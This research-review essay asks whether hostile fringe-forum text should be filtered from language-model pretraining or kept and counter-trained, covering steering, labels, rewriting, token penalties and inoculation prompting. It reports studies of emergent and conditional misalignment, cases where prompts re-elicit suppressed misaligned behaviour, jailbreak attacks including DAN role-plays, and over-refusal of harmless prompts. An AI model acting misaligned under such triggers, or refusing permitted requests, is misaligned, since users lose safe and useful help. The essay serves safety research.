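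C4's word list also removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that modern open corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent the dialect. A developer who used such a list to filter out fringe forums would also remove text written by some of the people those forums attack.

### What happened when researchers added 4chan

Li and colleagues argue for keeping some 4chan text in the training data. They held the amount of clean web text constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, from 0 to 25 percent of the corpus, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version of the one-billion-parameter model twice, from different random starting points.

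The researchers then tried four ways to make the models less toxic. The first was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text. For the second, steering, they chose the 30 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activations best separated toxic from harmless text, and pushed those activations towards the harmless side. The other two were preference training and training on example dialogues.

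The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan. "Fragments" are the passages chosen to provoke toxic completions, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text. Lower values are better throughout.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 4chan | Fragments: clean | Fragments: 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
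| Respectful prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Example dialogues | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

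The untreated 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan. With more 4chan data, the steered models were more toxic, but less toxic than the steered clean model.

The same steering strength raises the 4chan model's loss more, so a fair comparison has to account for loss. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, increasing perplexity from about 14 to 25, while the clean model's perplexity rose only to about 18. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better after accounting for loss. Weak steering brings it to 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model is still at 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. On the fragments, the advantage almost disappears, with the 4chan model at 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model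 at 13.33 at a loss of 2.88.

Adding 4chan text had little effect on general ability. The models scored between 31.2 and 32.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Random guessing would yield 25 percent, so these models may be too weak for the exam to reveal much damage.

Li and colleagues think that 4chan text makes the model's representation of toxicity easier to separate from other information. A model trained on clean text may represent toxicity along a direction that also carries unrelated information, as their toy network did for features with little data, so pushing against that direction does more damage. To check this, they trained simple classifiers called probes to recognise toxic statements from the activations of single attention heads. The probes were on average about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model with 25 percent 4chan text, and probes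 on more heads reached high accuracy.

That average difference is small, though steering uses only the best heads. The probes also compared 0 with 25 percent 4chan, while steering worked best at 10 percent, so greater separability can't fully explain the results. The prompt's effect could also have a simpler explanation. A model trained on two very different sources can use a respectful opening to predict which kind of text follows. The opening would make less difference to a model trained only on clean text, which has less variety to choose from.

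### Whether an edgy instruction would work better too

Li and colleagues asked their models to be less toxic and never to be edgier. Their prompt results can still be put in the form of $\Delta$, with a respectful instruction $r$ in place of the edgy one:

$$\Delta_r = [T(D,r)-T(D,n)] - [T(D\setminus F,r)-T(D\setminus F,n)].$$

Here $T$ is toxicity instead of forum-likeness, and the neutral condition $n$ is no instruction. On ToxiGen, the prompt lowered toxicity by 20.43 points in the 4chan model and 9.28 in the clean model, so $\Delta_r$ is −11.15. On the fragments, $\Delta_r$ is −21.09 because the prompt had almost no effect on the clean model. Training on 4chan made the model respond more strongly to an instruction about its manner.

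Keeping forum text might also make an edgy instruction more effective. This is an inference. If a model has a more separable direction for toxicity, it should be easier to steer toward toxicity as well as away from it. A developer who kept the text so that the model would be easier to keep polite would then also make it easier to make edgy, while removing the text would weaken instructions of both kinds.

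The effect may not be symmetrical, though. The 4chan model started out more toxic, so there was more toxicity to remove, and post-training could suppress the edgy response without affecting the respectful one. The closest test used an algorithm to search for prompts that made the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded on 80 percent of the requests with the clean model and 82 percent with the 4chan model. The 4chan text made hardly any difference, but both rates were already high, and complying with a harmful request is different from adopting an edgy manner.

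Researchers could test the inference by giving all six versions a respectful instruction, a rude one, an edgy one and none, and scoring the output for forum register as well as toxicity. They could also steer each model in both directions and compare the results at equal loss. If separability is the cause, the respectful and edgy instructions should both have stronger effects as the share of 4chan text rises, and level off at about the same share. If only the edgy instruction's effect kept growing, the model would more likely be imitating the extra forum text.

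The experiment should include a control with equally toxic text from elsewhere, as well as much smaller amounts of 4chan text. Even 5 percent is about 2,000 times the estimated share of Kiwi Farms documents in the original Dolma, and removing a share that small might have no measurable effect.

### What toxicity filters cost

The classic evidence on the drawbacks of filtering comes from small models that are now several years old. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, most of them on corpora filtered in different ways. For the toxicity tests, they removed every C4 document whose Perspective toxicity score was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 kept 98 percent of the corpus and hardly changed performance on question answering. A threshold of 0.3 kept 61 percent and lowered performance by an average of 2.7 percent. The most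 heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task.

Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain the loss in question answering. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8 percent of the corpus also shrank the training data, yet raised performance by 1.7 percent. The model trained without that 8 percent was also the best at recognising toxicity.

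A filter that removed only fringe forums should hurt a model's performance far less, since it would remove so little text. It might also reduce toxic output less. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, an open corpus. Removing social text, about 1 percent of the corpus, barely changed their combined score for toxic output (+0.4), while removing books, about 7 percent, lowered it by 6.2. The Pile's creators had already left out some sources as too toxic, so this result doesn't show what removing 4chan would do. But it is consistent with models learning a good deal of hostile language from fiction, which a forum filter would leave in place.

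Filtering for quality can work against filtering for toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues kept the text that most resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, models trained on it answered questions better but produced more toxic text. Nearly all developers filter for quality, so a model might still be fairly toxic even if they remove fringe-forum text.

### Why filtering works better against knowledge than against manner

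Filtering can be very effective at keeping specialist knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a technical list, about 8 percent of the main corpus. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards could withstand.

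Toxicity filters haven't produced such lasting effects. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that filters work better on knowledge than on tendencies. A technical fact is precise and comes from few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can presumably learn it from almost any quarrel.

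If this is right, filtering should affect some parts of a forum's register more than others. Board slang, post-number formatting and nicknames for enemies resemble specialist knowledge, since they come from relatively few sources. Contempt for the reader and mock disbelief are closer to tendencies. A filtered model might therefore stop writing "kek" but still produce sneering replies. The invented reply about egg prices contains no word unique to a forum, so a filtered model could well produce it unchanged.

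Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text in its context. The filtered biology models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. A chatbot trained without forum text could probably still copy slang from a hostile thread, especially if it was instructed to match the thread's tone, as in the Grok incident.

When Rathi and Radford tried to prevent models from learning medicine, filtering out individual tokens worked even better than dropping whole documents. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as badly as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. It would need about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model of the same size. Token filtering probably works better because models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases inside English documents.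 A model could learn board slang from quotations in news reports in the same way, and masking would hide the slang but keep the rest of the report.

Tone is harder to mask than medical content. A classifier can recognise "catheter" as a medical word, but "stay" and "asleep" are harmless unless combined in a parting jibe like "stay asleep". Rathi and Radford doubt that their results on refusals would carry over to toxicity. After token removal, they trained a model to refuse medical questions, and it refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. They think the model could identify medical questions simply by their unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words, so a model that had seen little of it could not identify it this way.

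In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model, mostly through fiction and role-play.

### Rewriting the text

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrite abusive passages and keep the rewritten versions in the data. They instruct a language model to remove the toxicity from each passage. As the model writes, they compare its predictions with those of a small model fine-tuned on hate speech, and lower the probability of the tokens that the small model favours most by comparison. They generate several versions of each passage and keep the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

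They then fine-tuned existing models on the rewritten text and had them continue ToxiGen statements. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL and from 0.59 to 0.16 for Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on text rewritten with the instruction alone lowered the chance only to 0.48, so most of that model's reduction came from the comparison with the hate-speech model.

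The fine-tuned models wrote less varied and less fluent text. The perplexity of GPT2-XL's output rose from 17.53 to 21.45, and the measure of distinct word pairs fell by about half. MMLU accuracy fell by one percentage point for GPT2-XL and by just over two for Llama. Shao and colleagues did not pretrain a model on rewritten text, and the effect may be much weaker when the rewritten passages are a tiny part of a huge corpus.

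They also warn that rewriting can lose sarcasm and emotional intensity. A developer worried about edgy replies might welcome that loss in forum threads, though not in novels or satire. But rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning, so a thread's conspiracy theory would stay in the corpus in calmer prose. A model trained on it might sound less like a forum but still make the same claims. Developers would have to decide separately whether to drop the claims, keep them or add a correction.

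### What to check after filtering

With the same kind of matched models as in the retraining design, developers can find out whether a filter worked by making four comparisons:

1. Score the replies to the edgy instruction for forum register, with the neutral and rude instructions as controls. Slang and formatting need separate scores from stance and claims, because the filter may remove the slang and leave the rest.
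2. Test whether the model can still recognise hate. The test should include politely worded hate and counter-speech that quotes abuse, since a model may do well on obvious insults and fail on both.
3. Measure general ability with question answering and with the loss on ordinary text. Separate results for African American Language and for writing about transgender people would reveal damage that an overall average could hide.
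4. Fine-tune the filtered model briefly on forum posts, and record how many tokens it needs before its edgy replies match those of the unfiltered model. Fine-tune a second copy on ordinary Reddit comments. If a few hundred forum posts are enough, the filter offers little protection once anyone can fine-tune the model. If the Reddit comments work almost as well, the model probably never lost the manner and lacked only some of the vocabulary.

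## Keeping the text and training the model against it

Developers can keep fringe-forum text in the training data and use counter-conditioning instead of filtering it out. They can label the text, comment on it or penalise its effect during pretraining, or discourage similar output in later training. These methods usually reduce toxic or harmful output under ordinary prompts. An edgy instruction is a harder test because following it means writing something close to what the model was trained not to produce.

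### Labels that mark bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a method they call conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored each sentence in the training data with a toxicity classifier, then put one special token before it if the score was acceptable and another if it wasn't. The model learned to predict these tokens along with the sentences. To get clean text, the researchers prompted the model with the token for acceptable sentences.

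The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of their unprompted text was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels. Filtering also reduced toxicity substantially but, unlike labelling, it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Labelling was less effective when it began halfway through training.

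The researchers also had another language model write prompts meant to provoke offensive replies and improve those prompts over ten rounds. The labelled model stayed up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising when the test ended.

Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) added toxicity information to samples of 2,000 tokens, much longer than a sentence, and 4.14 percent of these samples scored above 0.5 for toxicity. At that size, a forum thread with one short rant could easily be classed as non-toxic.

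A label can also name the source of a text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), putting Wikipedia's web address at the start of a prompt made a model's output less toxic, and the effect was larger if the model had been trained on texts labeled with such addresses. A forum's address would presumably make the output more toxic.

### Rewriting harmful text and commenting on it

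In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with several ways of reusing harmful web pages. They rewrote pages to explain the harm, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and inserted a tag to flag harmful passages. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. When their 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, writes text, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag. Together, these measures cut the share of successful attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 percent.

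*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) puts a safety label after each passage instead of before it. If the passage is unsafe, an end-of-text token follows the label, so the model learns to stop there. The label's position probably matters for edgy instructions. A model trained with labels before the text learns what to write after a "bad" label, and an edgy instruction could have the same effect as that label. With labels after the text, the model learns to judge what it has just written, though it may produce one unsafe passage before it stops.

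In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, a method published in August 2026, Minder and colleagues inserted comments in the assistant's own voice into the training text. They began with 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3 and used the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to find harmful documents, which made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. They annotated all of these and an equal amount of harmless text, about 10 percent of documents in total. A language model read each document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, guided by a written list of values called a constitution. A model trained on an annotated forum thread would learn to predict both the posts and the assistant's comment on them.

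The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on the 500 billion tokens and gave them all the same post-training. One version had no reflections, and training for another ignored the harmful documents. The other three had reflections throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or in both.

Early reflections had the largest effect on values. Minder and colleagues found that, on moral dilemmas the training did not target, the model with reflections throughout training chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Adding reflections only in midtraining did not improve these choices. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, early reflections improved these choices by only about 2 points, so the benefit may grow with more training.

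The timing of the reflections mattered less for jailbreaks. All three versions trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary and filtered models did, and adding reflections only during midtraining worked at least as well as adding them early. The attacks included DAN role-plays, which were the closest thing in the study to an instruction to be edgy.

The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the example dialogues expressed the same persona as the reflections. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the jailbreak resistance, raising the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing in 5 percent safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 percent.

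One small-scale result supports keeping the harmful text. When the model learned to predict the reflections but not the harmful documents around them, it followed the constitution barely better than an ordinary model. However, the tests of values were multiple-choice, and a model could choose the right answer to a dilemma but still write sneering text when told to be edgy.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

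Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, kept the existing training data and added millions of generated articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. These made up about 1 percent of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. When asked what it would do as an AI assistant in such situations, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate only from 45 to 31 percent.

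The rate also fell on questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had generated no documents, from 40 to 6 percent. After post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it was 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the one with the added documents. Adding the documents only in midtraining achieved most of the benefit, unlike the reflections in the moral dilemmas.

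Forum language is a different target from discussion of AI, though. The added documents describe how AI assistants behave, and the test is about how an AI assistant would behave, so the model can directly apply what it has read. Forum posts are by people and mostly about other subjects, and the model may pick up a way of talking from them. Reading about honest AI systems might not change how the model imitates an angry poster. Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest that an edgy instruction also moves the model away from its usual assistant persona.

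Documents aimed more directly at this problem could show an AI that is told to be politically incorrect and responds with blunt jokes or a well-sourced dissenting argument, but without contempt for anyone. The study did not test such documents, so this is an extrapolation.

### Penalising the tokens that promote toxicity

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the most influential documents cut toxicity very little. Their method, IF-Guide, reduced it much more by keeping the documents and penalising the model for predicting certain tokens in them.

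They first used influence functions to estimate how much each training token promotes toxic continuations, and subtracted its influence on harmless ones. This avoids selecting common words that make every kind of text more likely. They then selected up to 2 percent of the tokens, favouring documents with many influential ones. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document $x$, the training loss is

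$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \ln p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \ln p(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the text. The second has the opposite sign, so it falls as the selected tokens become less likely. The researchers set $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, to 1.

The table shows how often a model with one billion parameters produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25. A second classifier detected "implicit toxicity", such as stereotypes and veiled insults.

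| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Implicit toxicity, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 84.8% | 56.3% |
| Toxicity filtering | 35.7% | 51.3% | 41.0% |
| Preference training | 43.3% | 69.2% | 40.6% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 10.1% | 23.0% |

The penalty raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 18.74 to 22.22. Applying the penalty to an already trained model hurt fluency far less and reduced toxicity about as much.

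The penalty's advantage over labels is that it applies wherever the selected tokens occur, so the model doesn't learn a separate "bad" mode. The model can still produce toxic text, though. When Coalson and colleagues steered it against the direction that suppresses toxicity, its output became almost uniformly toxic. An automated search for hostile prompts succeeded against it 22 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 43 percent for an ordinary model and a preference-trained one.

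IF-Guide could in principle target the edgy response more directly. Researchers could contrast forum-like replies with equally rude replies that are not forum-like, instead of contrasting toxic and harmless continuations. Training would then penalize what is particular to the forum, if the influence scores can identify it.

### Requesting the bad trait during later training

Preference training seemed to weaken malice more than impoliteness in OLMo-3, but it may leave much of the underlying behaviour in place. In the IF-Guide study, it changed a model's internal predictions of toxic words only in the last three layers, where the average probability of those words fell from 0.16 to 0.13.

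In inoculation prompting, a less obvious approach, developers take the training examples that show a bad trait and add a system prompt asking for that trait. They leave the prompt out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish in every training example. When the instruction was left out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

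The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code when the training prompt called them malicious and evil. An irrelevant instruction did not help. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so that training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Developers could inoculate a model against forum language by putting an instruction to write like a hostile forum poster before each forum-style example.

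Finding a suitable instruction can be difficult. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts requesting bad advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because the original model refused. Telling the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

### Whether an edgy instruction undoes the training

Labels and inoculation prompts may teach a model to use the forum register only when someone requests it, and an edgy instruction is such a request. A simple model of labelling shows the problem. Let $b(i)$ be the probability, in effect, that a model assigns to "bad" text coming next after instruction $i$. The probability of a reply $x$ is then

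$$p(x \mid i) = b(i)\,p(x \mid \text{bad}) + [1-b(i)]\,p(x \mid \text{good}).$$

Suppose 40 percent of replies are forum-like after a "bad" label and 1 percent after a "good" one. If a neutral instruction gives $b = 0.02$, about 1.8 percent of replies will be forum-like. If an edgy instruction raises $b$ to 0.5, 20.5 percent will be. In this example, the labels keep forum-like text out of ordinary replies without making it much harder to request.

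Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then asked it general questions under other system prompts. Misalignment was especially high under a prompt that combined two of the lines xAI blamed for the Grok incident, one about offending people and one about matching the tone of the post. Even a prompt telling the model to be a truth-seeking AI produced some misalignment.

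Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned under these prompts, so the two lines were not enough to make either model misbehave on ordinary questions. This fits xAI's view that the hostile threads mattered.

This is good evidence that an edgy instruction can bring back behaviour that inoculation has suppressed. But the training data was code, and the researchers measured misaligned answers in general, not forum language. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on insecure code without inoculation, so it doesn't show whether inoculation makes things worse than training without it when the user asks for edginess.

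In another experiment, inoculation clearly made things worse under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. Inoculation with a prompt about role-playing an unexpected character almost eliminated this, but repeating that prompt brought the rate to nearly 100 percent. When told to be funny while role-playing, some of the models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time.

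In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts bring a trait back. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the inoculation prompt. Prompts brought back more misaligned answers when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. This doesn't prove that internal similarity causes the effect, but developers could measure it to identify risky edgy instructions before release.

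Choosing a better inoculation prompt may not help. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that best suppressed misalignment also triggered it most strongly when he used them again. A prompt that suppresses forum language well would have to be good at producing it, so it would probably resemble an edgy instruction.

Some results are more favourable. After training on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time with the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Reworded prompts produced none. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem in another model. But forum posts are not the model's own writing and don't come with careful reasoning, so the less favourable results are probably more relevant.

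O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid accidental triggers by inventing a new token. During midtraining, a model read documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave only in contexts marked by this token. The researchers then trained it on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, a 120-billion-parameter model had a broad misalignment rate of 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for a control. However, prompts similar to those used in training still increased misalignment, and the results did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

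*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines another possible fix, which is to train an inoculated model to give its usual answers even when the inoculation prompt is used again. Doing the same with edgy instructions might remove the forum language, but it would also teach the model to ignore a user who just wants a blunter answer.

Adding good examples doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful dialogues seemed well behaved until a prompt resembled the coding data. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that clean, contrasting data can strengthen a backdoor in small models.

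### How the methods compare

The results below come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Stage | Main cost | Main result | Tested under an edgy instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels before text | Pretraining | Scoring every sentence | Toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 | No, but tested with hostile prompts |
| Rewriting, refusals and tags | Pretraining | Generating about 100 billion tokens | Successful attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% | No |
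| First-person reflections | Pretraining, with matching post-training | Generating about 2.7 billion tokens | Risky choices fell by about 18 points | No, but tested with DAN role-plays |
| Documents about well-behaved AI | Pretraining or midtraining | Generating about 1% extra data; up to 4 points lower on general ability | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | No |
| Penalty on influential tokens | Pretraining or fine-tuning | Scoring tokens, at 7.5 processor-hours per billion; some loss of fluency | Prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 59.1% to 6.5% | No, but tested with toxic and hostile prompts |
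| Preference training | Post-training | Collecting pairs of better and worse replies | Prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 59.1% to 43.3% | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Post-training | One added instruction per example | Large drop in misalignment without the prompt | Yes, for misalignment but not forum language; misalignment returned |
| Inoculation with an invented token | Midtraining and post-training | Generating about 300 million tokens | Broad misalignment fell from 41% to 17% | No, but similar prompts raised misalignment |

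Methods that start early in pretraining also require training a new model. Each version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) took about 5,000 processor-hours, and each of Tice and colleagues' larger models took about 20,000. A developer who already has a model could more easily try the token penalty, preference training or inoculation.

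### Satire and unpopular views

People who want models to write satire or argue for unpopular views can object that requests to be edgy are often legitimate. A comedian may want a cruel joke about a government department, and a debating student may need the best case for a position that most people dislike. Some unpopular views also turn out to be right, and a model that can't state them can do little to help people examine them.

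They can also object to who decides what counts as harmful. A toxicity classifier may misclassify mockery as abuse, and a constitution applies its writers' values to millions of documents. Safety training can also make a model refuse too much. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models of the same size. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3 percent, but more attacks succeeded.

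A developer can reply that satire doesn't need a forum's slang or its contempt for particular groups. Keeping the text should also suit satirists better than filtering it out, because the model still learns what it is supposed to mock. The inoculation studies give some reason to think that training can separate a style from a bad trait. O'Brien and colleagues' model gave less risky advice but still learned to write in German or Shakespearean prose from the same examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, a model trained to be playful and brief stayed playful after inoculation against brevity. Mockery and contempt may be harder to separate because they often occur together.

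A test of any method should therefore measure both what the model can still do and what it has stopped doing. Researchers could give the model the same topics before and after training, including unpopular positions from both the left and the right. They would ask for a civil argument, a piece of satire and an edgy reply. They would also try an edgy instruction worded like the labels or inoculation prompts used in training. Readers would judge the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. The figures below are illustrative.

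| Result | Before training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the unpopular view civilly on request | 90% | 88% | 55% |
| Writes satire that readers recognise as satire | 80% | 78% | 35% |
| Forum-like replies to the edgy instruction | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Forum-like replies when the wording resembles training | 8% | 3% | 15% |

Method B has made the model much worse at dissent and satire, and certain prompt wordings still bring back the forum language. The researchers would miss both problems if they measured only replies to the ordinary edgy instruction, where method B looks slightly better.

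Researchers can also check whether a method suppresses the forum's manner or the opinion itself. They take one claim in two forms, such as the sneering reply about egg prices and its polite rewrite, and measure the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, of each under the edgy instruction $e$. The model's preference for the forum form is

$$R = \ell(\text{forum form} \mid e) - \ell(\text{civil form} \mid e).$$

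Suppose the values before training are −3.0 for the forum form and −3.2 for the civil one, so $R$ is 0.2. If training changes them to −3.9 and −3.2, $R$ falls to −0.7, and the model is less likely to use the forum's manner but can still express the opinion. If training changes them to −3.9 and −4.1, $R$ is still 0.2. The model is then less likely to express the opinion at all, but when it does, it is as likely as before to use the forum's manner.
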